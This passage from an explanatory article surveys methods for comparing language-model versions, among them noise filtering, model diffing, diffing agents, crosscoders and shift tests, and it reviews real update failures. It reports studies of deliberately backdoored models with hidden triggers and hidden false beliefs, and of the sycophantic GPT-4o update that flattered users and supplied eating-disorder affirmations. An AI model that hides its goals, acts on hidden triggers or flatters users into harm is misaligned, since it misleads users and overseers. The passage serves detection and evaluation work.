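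Running the candidate twice as well solves this problem. For one question, let p be the probability that the incumbent offers a refund and q the probability that the candidate does. Two incumbent runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two candidate runs with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each differs with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two probabilities from the third gives

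p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)².

This excess is zero only when the two versions offer refunds equally often. It is never negative, so changes on different questions can't cancel out. The table shows the expected numbers of differences for three possible candidates.

| Candidate's behaviour | Incumbent vs incumbent | Incumbent vs candidate | Candidate vs candidate | Excess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
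| Same as the incumbent | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Opposite answer on 60 of the 820 settled questions | 90 | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| Never offers a refund on the 180 uncertain questions | 90 | 90 | 0 | 45 |

The excess measures the amount of change, which may not equal the number of questions affected. In the last row, 180 questions each contribute (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25.

These totals don't identify which differences are real. In the second row, 60 of the 150 differences are real changes and 90 are noise. The operator could run each version five more times on those 150 questions and keep only the questions where all five incumbent replies differ from all five candidate replies. Every real change in this example would pass. A question on which both versions choose between two answers with equal probability would pass with probability 1/512, so probably none of the 90 would. The extra 1,500 replies take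 computing time but no labels, and reviewers would read 60 cases instead of 150.

The rule is strict and would discard smaller shifts in behaviour, including nearly all of the change in the last row. An operator who worries about occasional errors needs more runs and a looser rule.

### Showing reviewers each fault once

Even after an operator removes the noise, a few faults may account for most of the remaining differences. McKeeman notes that random testing keeps finding the same bug until someone fixes it. In *Taming Compiler Fuzzers*, Chen, Groce and colleagues (2013) used Csmith to test one version of GCC for a few days and collected 3,799 failing programs, which came from 46 bugs. Some bugs appeared thousands of times more often than others. The researchers knew of several industrial compiler developers who had stopped using Csmith because sorting through the failures took too long.

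One way to remove duplicates is to shrink each failing test. McKeeman's software deleted a statement or simplified a number, ran the test again, and kept the change if the failure persisted. Reducing one program often took 10,000 or more compilations, but a program of 500 to 600 lines typically shrank to a few lines. Chen and colleagues found that after shrinking, 1,797 of their 2,501 crash-causing programs were exact copies of others. The method removed only 23 of the 1,298 programs that a compiler had silently mistranslated.

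For the failures that remained, they ranked the tests so that reviewers would see different kinds early:

1. Measure how much each pair of tests differs, for example in their text or in which parts of the compiler they use.
2. Put one test at the top of the list.
3. Add the test that is furthest from its nearest neighbour already on the list, and repeat.

Near-copies of a listed test therefore end up towards the bottom. Users can also start the list with examples of known bugs, which pushes similar cases down. This ranking helped reviewers find the distinct crash bugs 32 times faster, and the distinct mistranslation bugs 2.6 times faster, than reading in random order. It also worked better than grouping the tests into clusters and picking one from each.

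An operator can adapt both steps to language models. A program can shrink a prompt by deleting one sentence at a time and keeping each deletion if the two model versions' outputs still differ by more than noise. It can rank the cases by the distances between embeddings of the outputs, which DiffUse also measures to form clusters. A language model can also summarise recurring differences.

But shrinking a test case can make it useless as evidence of a bug. Yang and colleagues found that existing tools for shrinking C programs did this by introducing undefined behaviour. A shortened prompt could similarly become so vague that both answers are acceptable. It is also harder to tell whether two failures have the same cause in a model than in a program, because a model may have no equivalent of a single faulty line of code. Reviewers should therefore check a few cases from each group before treating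 the group as one fault.

The operator should still keep a count of the original cases in each group, because an estimate of Δ has to include all of them.

### A found fault and a failure rate

Finding an input on which the candidate fails proves that the problem exists, but it doesn't show how often users will encounter it, because the number of failures depends on how the search generates its inputs. Yang and colleagues point out that they could have made a compiler's crash rate as high as they liked by adjusting Csmith to trigger known bugs more often. On one of Wang and colleagues' models, random search found disagreements for 0% of requests and PrecisionDiff found them for 68%, and neither figure estimates how often they would occur in ordinary use.

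Importance weighting can't turn these results into a rate, because the operator usually doesn't know how likely the search was to produce an artificial input or how often users would send it.

McKeeman heard developers dismiss randomly generated tests with "Nobody would do that". Yang and colleagues have some evidence against this objection. On at least eight occasions, developers of ordinary software independently reported a bug that Csmith had already found. Randomly generated tests can therefore reveal faults that matter in practice, though these cases don't show what share of the bugs Csmith found matter.

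A search that finds nothing is similarly hard to interpret, because there may be failures in cases it didn't cover. By contrast, if reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen outputs and find no failures, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000.

The two methods work well together. Suppose a search finds that the candidate in the message example marks cooking instructions such as "beat the eggs" as abusive. Without needing any labels, the operator can look for cooking instructions in the 10,000 recorded messages and find 40. If the versions differ on 15 of those and reviewers confirm that the candidate is wrong on 12, the fault affects about 0.12% of messages, or more if the operator missed some cooking instructions. For a more dangerous fault, the operator may not need to know the rate, because one reproducible failure can be reason enough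 to hold the candidate back.

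## Comparing language model versions when outputs are free text

The methods described so far need a program to check whether two outputs match. Two free-text replies almost never match, even when they come from the same model, so sending reviewers the cases where versions differ would mean sending them nearly every case.

Reviewers need to know how the versions differ systematically and which of those differences matter. *Model diffing* means finding and describing these differences, either in the models' outputs or in their internal workings.

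A systematic difference between model versions can be invisible in any single pair of replies. The language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind found that when asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero a man and often named him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the hero's gender and name. A reviewer would have no reason to object to a single story about Elias Thorne.

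### Turning pairs of replies into testable descriptions

One approach is to have a language model read the pairs and propose general descriptions, then test those descriptions on new prompts. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, do this in six steps:

1. Give both models the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations between people and chatbots.
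2. Have a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) list the differences between each pair of replies, noting which model shows each property more.
3. Remove the models' names from these notes, convert the notes to embeddings and cluster them. "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" then land in the same cluster.
4. Have the language model summarise each cluster as one hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
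5. Put the names back to see which model the notes in the cluster mostly refer to. Discard the cluster if fewer than 65% of them point to the same model.
6. Test each hypothesis with a language model as judge, first on the original replies, to remove hypotheses that they don't support, and then on replies to 500 new prompts.

DiffUse also clusters differences, but it uses embeddings of the replies and gives people examples to read. The method here clusters written notes and produces a sentence that someone can check.

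The judge sees a hypothesis, a prompt and the two replies in random order. It decides which reply shows the behaviour more, or that neither does, without knowing which model the hypothesis names. Let J be 1 if it picks the model named in the hypothesis, −1 if it picks the other model, and 0 if it picks neither. For n pairs of replies,

frequency = (number of pairs with J ≠ 0) / n

accuracy = (number of pairs with J = 1) / (number of pairs with J ≠ 0).

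Accuracy here measures how well the hypothesis predicts which model shows the behaviour, so 50% is no better than chance. It does not measure whether the replies are correct.

Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into one score, the share of pairs that support the hypothesis minus the share that contradict it, which equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Kempf and colleagues point out that a behaviour with 10% frequency and 100% accuracy scores 0.1, and so does one with 100% frequency and 55% accuracy. On 500 pairs, the first has 50 for and none against, and the second has 275 for and 225 against. The evidence for the first is much stronger, with a McNemar's z of about 7.1 compared with 2.2 for the second.

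### Harmful advice and new tables

Kempf and colleagues tested the pipeline on a *model organism*, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known behaviour. Theirs was a copy of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. This training makes a model give harmful advice on other subjects too. They also compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview. Three language models rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for how interesting it would be if true.

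| Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency | Interest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100.0% | 3.4% | 2.67 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives much shorter replies | 94.2% | 82.6% | 1.67 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen often invents facts | 71.3% | 39.1% | 3.33 |
| Gemini preview uses tables | 96.5% | 11.4% | 1.00 |
| Gemini preview uses headings and distinct sections | 70.0% | 87.4% | 1.00 |

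A frequency of 3.4% on 500 prompts is 17 pairs. The judge attributed the harmful advice to the fine-tuned model in all 17, but a hypothesis with a true accuracy of 84% would also get a perfect score about one time in 20. The result is convincing evidence of a difference but only a rough estimate of its size.

An operator who sorted the three Qwen hypotheses by frequency would read about short replies first and harmful advice last. Sorting by interest would not be much safer, because the raters may have been responding to the wording. A second method in the same paper produced a wordier hypothesis about the same tendency, describing the advice as counter-intuitive, potentially harmful and overconfident. It scored 4.33 for interest and had a frequency of 17.2%. This broader description covers more replies, so neither hypothesis's frequency can be read as the rate of harmful advice.

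The table hypothesis is easier to verify, because a program can search for the characters that make up a table. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's replies and 13.9% of the preview's. The judge's figure of 11.4% for tables is reasonably close to the direct count. The share of replies with equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Google had documented neither change.

The second method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into separate features. A third model processes both sets of replies, and the method looks for features that are active more often for one set than the other. The two methods did about equally well on accuracy and frequency, but the autoencoder's hypotheses were more literal. For example, it described the new tables as an increase in pipe and hyphen characters. It also did not identify that the fine-tuned Qwen's replies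 averaged 68 tokens (pieces of text, often whole words), compared with 496 for the original.

### Testing many hypotheses at once

A pipeline that proposes dozens of hypotheses will sometimes find a pattern that is due to chance. Testing 135 hypotheses at the usual 5% threshold would produce about seven passes even if the model were compared with itself. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau et al., 2026) uses a stricter threshold that limits the expected share of false hypotheses among those that pass to 5%.

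One method groups prompts by subject and has a language model write one hypothesis for each group, based on about 20 pairs of replies, about how the two models' replies differ. Another language model then scores how well replies to new prompts fit the hypothesis, seeing one reply at a time without being told which model wrote it. The hypothesis passes if these scores separate the two models.

A test of the pipeline compared two identical models, one of which was instructed to adopt a persona, and was repeated for 36 personas. In every run, at least one hypothesis that passed described the persona, even though the prompts written to reveal it were excluded. Requiring only one correct hypothesis is a lenient standard, since each run produced up to 35, but on average 65% of the remaining groups of prompts led to the right description.

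They then compared real models before and after three kinds of change, one of which was an edit to ten facts in a Llama 3 model. Yes-or-no personality tests showed almost no effect, but 41 of 135 hypotheses passed on average. The edited model tended to digress into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the USSR. One of the edited facts concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the edit had probably affected more than the facts it targeted.

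Another update trained a Llama 2 model to forget Harry Potter. With prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 hypotheses passed. With prompts asking for facts about people and other named subjects, an average of 10 out of 50 passed, and these described vaguer and less accurate answers. An operator who used only the personality prompts would have concluded that the update had no side effects.

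A hypothesis that passes may still be partly wrong. Pope and colleagues note that their hypotheses often combine several claims, because more clues make it easier to tell the models apart. If a hypothesis describes a model as "vague, brief and more willing to deceive", the first two claims could be enough for it to pass. Reviewers should therefore check each claim separately.

### Agents that write their own prompts

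A fixed set of prompts may never trigger a rare behaviour. Google DeepMind's *diffing agents* write their own prompts to look for differences between two models. Each agent is a language model that starts from an ordinary request and has up to ten turns. In each turn it can send new prompts to both models and request up to five replies from each. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, to try to disprove any difference it suspects, and to report no difference if none survives.

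The team ran 50 agents on each pair of models. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked out the most interesting findings, and the team spot-checked them. One finding was about requests for instructions on violence or making weapons. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added crisis helpline numbers when it refused, while Gemini 3 Pro gave them only when the user mentioned self-harm.

As a control, the team also gave the agents two copies of the same model, so any difference the agents reported was a false alarm. The team describes the false alarm rate as low and expects it would fall further if a separate agent checked each finding. That seems likely, because an agent that has already found a pattern in a few replies is not a good judge of whether the pattern is a coincidence.

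They then planted behaviours with hidden instructions that applied only to some prompts, such as "reply in French" when the prompt was under 30 words. An agent got half a point for identifying the behaviour and half for the trigger, with partial credit for a narrower version of either. One agent earned full marks by reporting that the model answered in French when English prompts were shorter than about 175 characters.

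The agents were generally better at finding the behaviour than the trigger. In one test, a model reversed its usual Python indentation whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. An agent noticed that one model indented by two spaces and the other by four, but did not connect the difference to animals. The team cautions that this imbalance may be due to their choice of behaviours and triggers. If it holds more widely, it is a serious limitation for an operator, who needs the trigger to work out which users a change affects and how often.

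The team also tested whether a second model was needed. They gave a nearly identical agent access to only the altered model and planted subtler changes, such as making replies about 10% longer. Agents that could compare two models almost always scored higher. Two-space indentation, for example, is normal, so it stands out as a change only when compared with a model that uses four spaces. In the animal test, the single-model agent reported instead that the model named nearly all its fictional dogs and cats Barnaby.

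### The hidden assumption about gender

Kempf et al. and Google DeepMind both tested a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to assume its user is a woman. For example, it answers "What should I wear to a wedding?" as if a woman had asked. Neither the pipeline nor the agents found this behaviour.

To investigate the failure, Kempf and colleagues first used prompts like the wedding question to confirm that training had given the model the behaviour. Then they had a language model rate how likely each of their 1,000 prompts was to reveal an assumption about gender. Only 57 were suitable. They collected 200 replies to each of those from the trained model and 200 from the original. Both models assumed a female user in fewer than 7% of replies, with no significant difference between them. A further test on 513 of the most suitable prompts from a pool of almost 20,000 gave the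 same result, so there was almost no difference to detect on these prompts.

The judge was also unreliable. It labeled one reply as assuming a female user because the reply advised modest clothing "especially for women", but labeled another reply with the same phrase as neutral.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the agents' failure, since they could have asked about weddings. They instead reported that the trained model wrote shorter replies with less formatting and no longer described itself as an AI when safety was at stake. The team checked several of these differences and confirmed them. It suspects that the differences were more noticeable than the intended behaviour, and considers this a failure of the model organism, not of the agent.

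That defence of the agent is fair, since it did find real differences, but it is less reassuring for an operator. A real update may also combine many obvious style changes with one subtle change that matters, and an agent that stops after confirming the first difference will tend to report the obvious ones. The operator could give later agents a list of known differences and ask for something else, much as compiler testers rank known bugs lower. Prompts about subjects where a hidden assumption would do harm, such as health or pay, would also help, but someone has to think of those subjects first.

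### Diff Mining: changes in token probabilities

A reply contains only the tokens that a model chose. Before each choice, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities can change long before the replies do. Suppose an update raises the probability of "chocolate" at some point in a text a hundredfold, from one in ten million to one in 100,000. People reading the replies would probably never notice.

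Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such changes by running a model and its fine-tuned copy on the same ordinary web text. At each position in the text, they calculate for every token v

d(v) = (fine-tuned model's score for v) − (original model's score for v).

One method lists the 100 tokens with the largest increases after fine-tuning at each of 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts, then counts how often each token made the lists. Tokens that keep appearing, whatever the text is about, suggest what the fine-tuning taught.

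Their most demanding test used a Llama 3.3 70B model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. One belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. "Chocolate" was among the 100 most increased tokens at 12.5% of positions, and "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in another belief, was among them at 14.9%. The method found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

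The results still depend on the choice of text. Multilingual text yielded words for colours, which relate to a belief about replies in Spanish, while mathematics problems yielded "odds" and "probability", which relate to a different belief.

Matching tokens to beliefs is much easier with a list of the beliefs. An investigator who saw only "chocolate" would have to guess what it meant, and the same ranking contained "XYZ", "for" and several single digits. Kocher and colleagues have some evidence that the tokens are useful without such a list. They fine-tuned models on false facts about baking and gave an AI investigator access to each model and its original. The investigator identified the subject of the training better when it also had the tokens. The tokens also helped it more than an earlier method based on internal activity, even when the training data contained twice as much ordinary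 text as text about baking.

These tests all used fine-tuning with a distinctive subject or style, and the differences may be less informative after a general update. Kempf and colleagues used a different calculation to compare token probabilities in the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and found mostly formatting differences, such as headings in place of bold text. Diff Mining also requires both models to divide text into tokens in the same way, and it needs the models' scores for all tokens, which API customers often can't get.

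### Crosscoders: changes in internal features

As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *crosscoder* is a small neural network that learns to describe two models' activations with one shared dictionary of *features*. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a subject or a habit of refusing. Only a few features are active on any piece of text, and the crosscoder has to reconstruct both models' activations from those.

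Each feature i has one set of weights for rebuilding model A's activations, aᵢ, and another for model B's, bᵢ. The ratio

‖aᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖),

where ‖·‖ is the size of the weights, is near 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally and near 1 for a feature that only A uses. Features at either extreme are candidates for real differences between the models.

Training favors shared features over features specific to one model, because a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models at once. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserve part of the dictionary for each model. They test promising features by *steering*, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes and seeing how its text changes.

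Researchers comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It answered more truthfully when they weakened the feature, and produced something close to propaganda when they strengthened it. Earlier research had led them to expect a feature of this kind, but not the one they found in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which controls refusals over copyright. When they strengthened that feature, the model refused on copyright grounds to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

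Most features in the reserved parts of the dictionary did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs with the main settings, but a feature in Llama for belief in American superiority appeared in only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using crosscoders for initial screening, followed by other tests.

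They also report that the method can struggle to compare a model with its own fine-tuned copy, which is often what an operator has to do. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) had already found a related problem, that most features a standard crosscoder assigned only to the chat version of a model were artifacts of the crosscoder's training and not truly specific to that version. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, redesigned the method for narrow fine-tuning by prioritising directions that change between the models. It reliably isolated the features responsible for the trained behaviour in ten model organisms. However, it only matched the performance of methods that don't use a feature dictionary, so a crosscoder is not obviously worth the extra work for this purpose.

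### An alarm for a behaviour someone can already measure

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) provides a test for when an operator knows which behaviour to worry about and wants to know only whether it has changed. The test requires a program that scores each reply from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity, and a tolerance ε for how far the distribution of scores may move.

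The test is a betting game like the one for ρ described earlier. For each new prompt, let b be the score of the incumbent's reply and b′ the score of the candidate's. A small neural network φ learns from earlier prompts to give higher values to scores that are more typical of the incumbent. The stake starts at 1, and each prompt multiplies it by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

Richter and colleagues define the distance between the two distributions as the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network could achieve. If the distance is at most ε, the multiplier averages at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. The bet is then fair or unfavourable, so if the stake ever reaches 20, the operator can conclude, as in the game for ρ, that the behaviour has moved beyond the tolerance.

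In one experiment, they removed the safety training from three models by fine-tuning, saved ten checkpoints of each, and set the test's tolerance to zero. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected a change in even the checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of trials, using at most 2,000 prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

Llama 3 also became more toxic after fine-tuning on each of five groups of tasks that had nothing to do with making it toxic. The most toxic of the five resulting models, whose training tasks included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

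An alarm doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. In a translation experiment, the second model was a much better translator than the first, and the test almost always raised an alarm within 100 prompts. The test also ignores which prompt produced which score. If the candidate became more toxic in one language and less toxic in another by the same amount, the overall distribution of scores could stay the same, and the test would then raise no alarm.

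The test can also miss rare changes, as Richter and colleagues acknowledge. Their rules keep φ between −½ and ½, so φ(b) and φ(b′) always differ by less than 1. If an update changes the scores on only a share s of prompts, the distance is therefore less than s. In one experiment, they set the tolerance at 0.0038, the distance produced by changing how Llama 3 samples its words. A change confined to fewer than 38 prompts in 10,000 always falls within this tolerance, no matter how severe it is.

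### What reviewers receive and what they must judge

None of these methods labels a reply as right or wrong, and none of them estimates Δ. They give reviewers different starting points.

| Method | What reviewers receive | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting pairs of replies, as in DiffUse | Examples | Which reply is better |
| Pipelines that test hypotheses | A description, with its frequency and accuracy | Whether each claim is true, and whether the change is harmful |
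| Diffing agents | A description, with the prompts and replies behind it | The same, and when the behaviour occurs |
| Diff Mining | A list of tokens | What behaviour, if any, the tokens point to |
| Crosscoders | Internal features to investigate | Whether a feature affects what users see |
| Behavioural shift test | An alarm about one measured behaviour | What changed, and whether it is an improvement |

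A description is often the most useful of these, because reviewers can turn it into an ordinary labelling task. Suppose an operator learns from a pipeline that the candidate gives harmful advice, and the judge has flagged 17 of 500 replies to typical prompts. Reviewers read all 17 and confirm 15. They also read a random 100 of the other 483, for a total of 117 labels, and find two harmful replies that the judge missed. Each miss represents 4.83 replies, so the estimate is 15 + 2 × 4.83, or about 25 harmful replies in 500. That is 5%, compared with the judge's 3.4%. The estimate is rough because the sample contained only two misses.

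Reviewers also have to decide whether a confirmed difference matters, which depends on the product. Tables may help someone reading on a large screen but may be useless in an app that reads replies aloud. A crisis helpline number at the end of a refusal may be irrelevant to most people who see it but important to a few. The operator can count how often each change occurs, but someone still has to decide whether clearer answers for everyone else justify giving 25 users bad advice.

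## What real model updates show

A few updates have gone wrong publicly enough for us to ask whether comparing the old and new versions' outputs would have led reviewers to the harm. The companies write the public accounts of these updates themselves, mostly after users have complained. Those accounts leave out failures that nobody noticed and most of those that a comparison caught before release, so we can use these cases to learn how reviews fail but not to estimate how often they do.

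### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In one example from *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger, and it supplied them.

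OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the review before release:

- Tests on fixed datasets, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good.
- A small number of users tried the new version, and their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage suggested that they liked it.
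- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.
- None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

OpenAI decided against holding the update back on the testers' impressions alone, citing the positive signals from users. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

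In this case people noticed a difference, and the company judged it acceptable. Sending reviewers more differences would not have helped if they had judged them the way the trial users did. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI then tested the updated model partly by those same ratings. A model trained to get users' approval will tend to score well on such a test, so a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

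The harm may also be hard to see in a single reply. An encouraging answer can look kind on its own but reinforce a bad decision when similar answers continue for months. In its first account, OpenAI concedes that it did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

A method that summarises differences might have turned "slightly off" into a claim that reviewers could check, such as "agrees with the user more often". That is a guess, but a precise claim would have made the decision easier. OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, so reviewers could have judged that behaviour against them.

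OpenAI had also tested many of the update's components separately, and each had looked beneficial, but it suspects that together they caused the problem. An operator who compares each change with the current model therefore still needs to compare the finished candidate with it. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, and will add tests for sycophancy.

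### A test that contained only primes

The opposite mistake is to conclude too much from a difference. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They first asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* repeated these figures. Many readers took the drop as proof that GPT-4 had become much less capable.

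The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology) that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They then tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version almost always guessed that these were prime too, while the June version almost always guessed composite.

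Two imaginary versions that cannot do the task at all show how this produces an apparent collapse:

| Version | Accuracy on 500 primes | Accuracy on 500 composites | Accuracy on all 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old: always answers "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| New: always answers "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |

On the primes alone, ρ is 100%, every difference counts against the new version, and Δ is 100 percentage points. The labels and the arithmetic are correct, and the comparison has found a real change in behaviour, but testing only primes makes that change look like a loss of ability. A reviewer could have caught this by noticing that every difference was a switch from "yes" to "no", and then testing composite numbers, for which "no" is the right answer.

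Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. With these included, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version scored 51.1% because it classified nearly every number as composite, but the earlier version's 84.0% is much better than the guessing that Narayanan and Kapoor described.

The choice of composites may explain the discrepancy. Chen and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on such a test. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30, so the same rule would have caught none of their composites.

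The March version may well have recognised easy composites and guessed on the rest. The match does not prove this, but the published examples fit. The March version correctly rejected 16,450 and 9,175, and it wrongly stated that 4,323 is not divisible by 3. If it did work this way, the June version lost something useful, though much less than the first figures implied.

The two sides agree that behaviour changed. When asked to think step by step, the June version usually gave only the answer, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour, since fine-tuning can suppress an ability without removing it. They add that this is little comfort to customers whose prompts have stopped working.

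In the same study, the measured effect of an update depended on what counted as a right answer. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that worked exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed everything except the code, the share rose from 52% to 70% between versions. The update therefore made GPT-4 worse for an operator whose software ran the replies directly, but better for one whose software removed the marks first. Reviewers need to label each output according to what the operator's own system would do with it.

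Chen and colleagues also checked one of their tests for noise. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June. When they ran the same version twice, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so the update caused most of the 27%.

### Which abusive messages the newer models missed

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, considered a customer who rents a model to detect toxic messages. They used five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, released over 18 months, and treated each of the ten pairs as an update. Each model classified 1,000 online comments, of which 41 were toxic, and 174 discussions from the programming site GitHub, of which 74 were toxic. The researchers repeated this with four different prompts.

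Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the 80 combinations of update, prompt and dataset. Overall, 10.9% of predictions were negative flips. In the GitHub data, 90% of these flips were on toxic discussions, although only 42.5% of the discussions were toxic. Most of the new errors there were therefore missed abuse, which some operators consider worse than false alarms. A reviewer reading the changed predictions would probably have noticed this pattern quickly, but it would not have shown up in average accuracy.

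Another way to choose what people read is to send them the outputs about which the model is least certain. Ma and colleagues measured certainty by running the same input 20 times with some randomness. For 63.8% of the negative flips, the model gave the same answer all 20 times. Reviewers who read only uncertain outputs would have missed these cases, but a comparison of versions includes every one of them. (Twenty identical answers are only rough evidence of certainty. A model that gives a different answer 10% of the time would still produce 20 identical ones in about one case in eight.)

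The effect of an update depended on the inputs and the prompt. One update lowered accuracy on the GitHub discussions by an average of 16.8 points and raised it on the online comments by 11.8. Another update, between two snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowered accuracy on the comments from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt, but raised it from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two examples. Operators should therefore compare versions using their own traffic and prompt. If accuracy falls, rewriting the prompt may recover it, but operators may not have long to do this work, since OpenAI had scheduled four of the five models for retirement in 2024.

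### Faults in the servers

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers for reasons that had nothing to do with a new model. Sam McAllister of Anthropic describes three overlapping faults in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025):

1. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
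2. From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies.
3. New code for choosing tokens exposed a fault in a compiler, which sometimes discarded the most probable token. An earlier workaround had been hiding this fault, and engineers had removed it because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

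Anthropic's usual tests did not capture the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes (postmortem quoted in Willison, 2025). A wrong token early in an answer may not change the final result, so a test that scores only the result can miss the error. Anthropic also tried changes on small groups of users first, but concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

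Comparing an old model with a new one could not have found these faults, because the model had not changed. Anthropic would have had to compare its live service with a copy known to be working, using the same prompts. Even then, the first fault would have been hard to find in its early weeks. A random sample of 100 requests would have had a 45% chance of containing no misrouted requests, and Anthropic would have needed about 375 requests for a 95% chance of including one. Some of the affected replies would also have looked normal.

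The third fault was even harder to detect because the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were running. A strict noise filter, such as one that keeps a difference only if it appears in all five repeated runs, would have discarded it. An operator looking for intermittent faults has to save the original outputs and compare how often failures occur. A simple program was enough to detect the stray characters, and Anthropic has added one to its checks before deployment.

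User reports were the main warning, but they were hard to interpret because each fault had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change. Its privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations that users had not reported. Similar rules can prevent an operator from sending reviewers the differences it finds in real traffic. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

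### Three changes to Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic explained another decline in quality, this time in its programming tool Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software and instructions around the model.

On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to shorten long waits. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much faster replies for most tasks, and it judged the trade-off worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Like OpenAI with GPT-4o, Anthropic had seen a difference before release and misjudged how much it would matter, but unlike OpenAI it had identified what users would lose.

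On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a fault that affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. The tool was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once after such a break, but it kept deleting reasoning at every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Comparing the old and new software on ordinary prompts would not have revealed the fault, because the inputs had to include a long pause and then several more turns.

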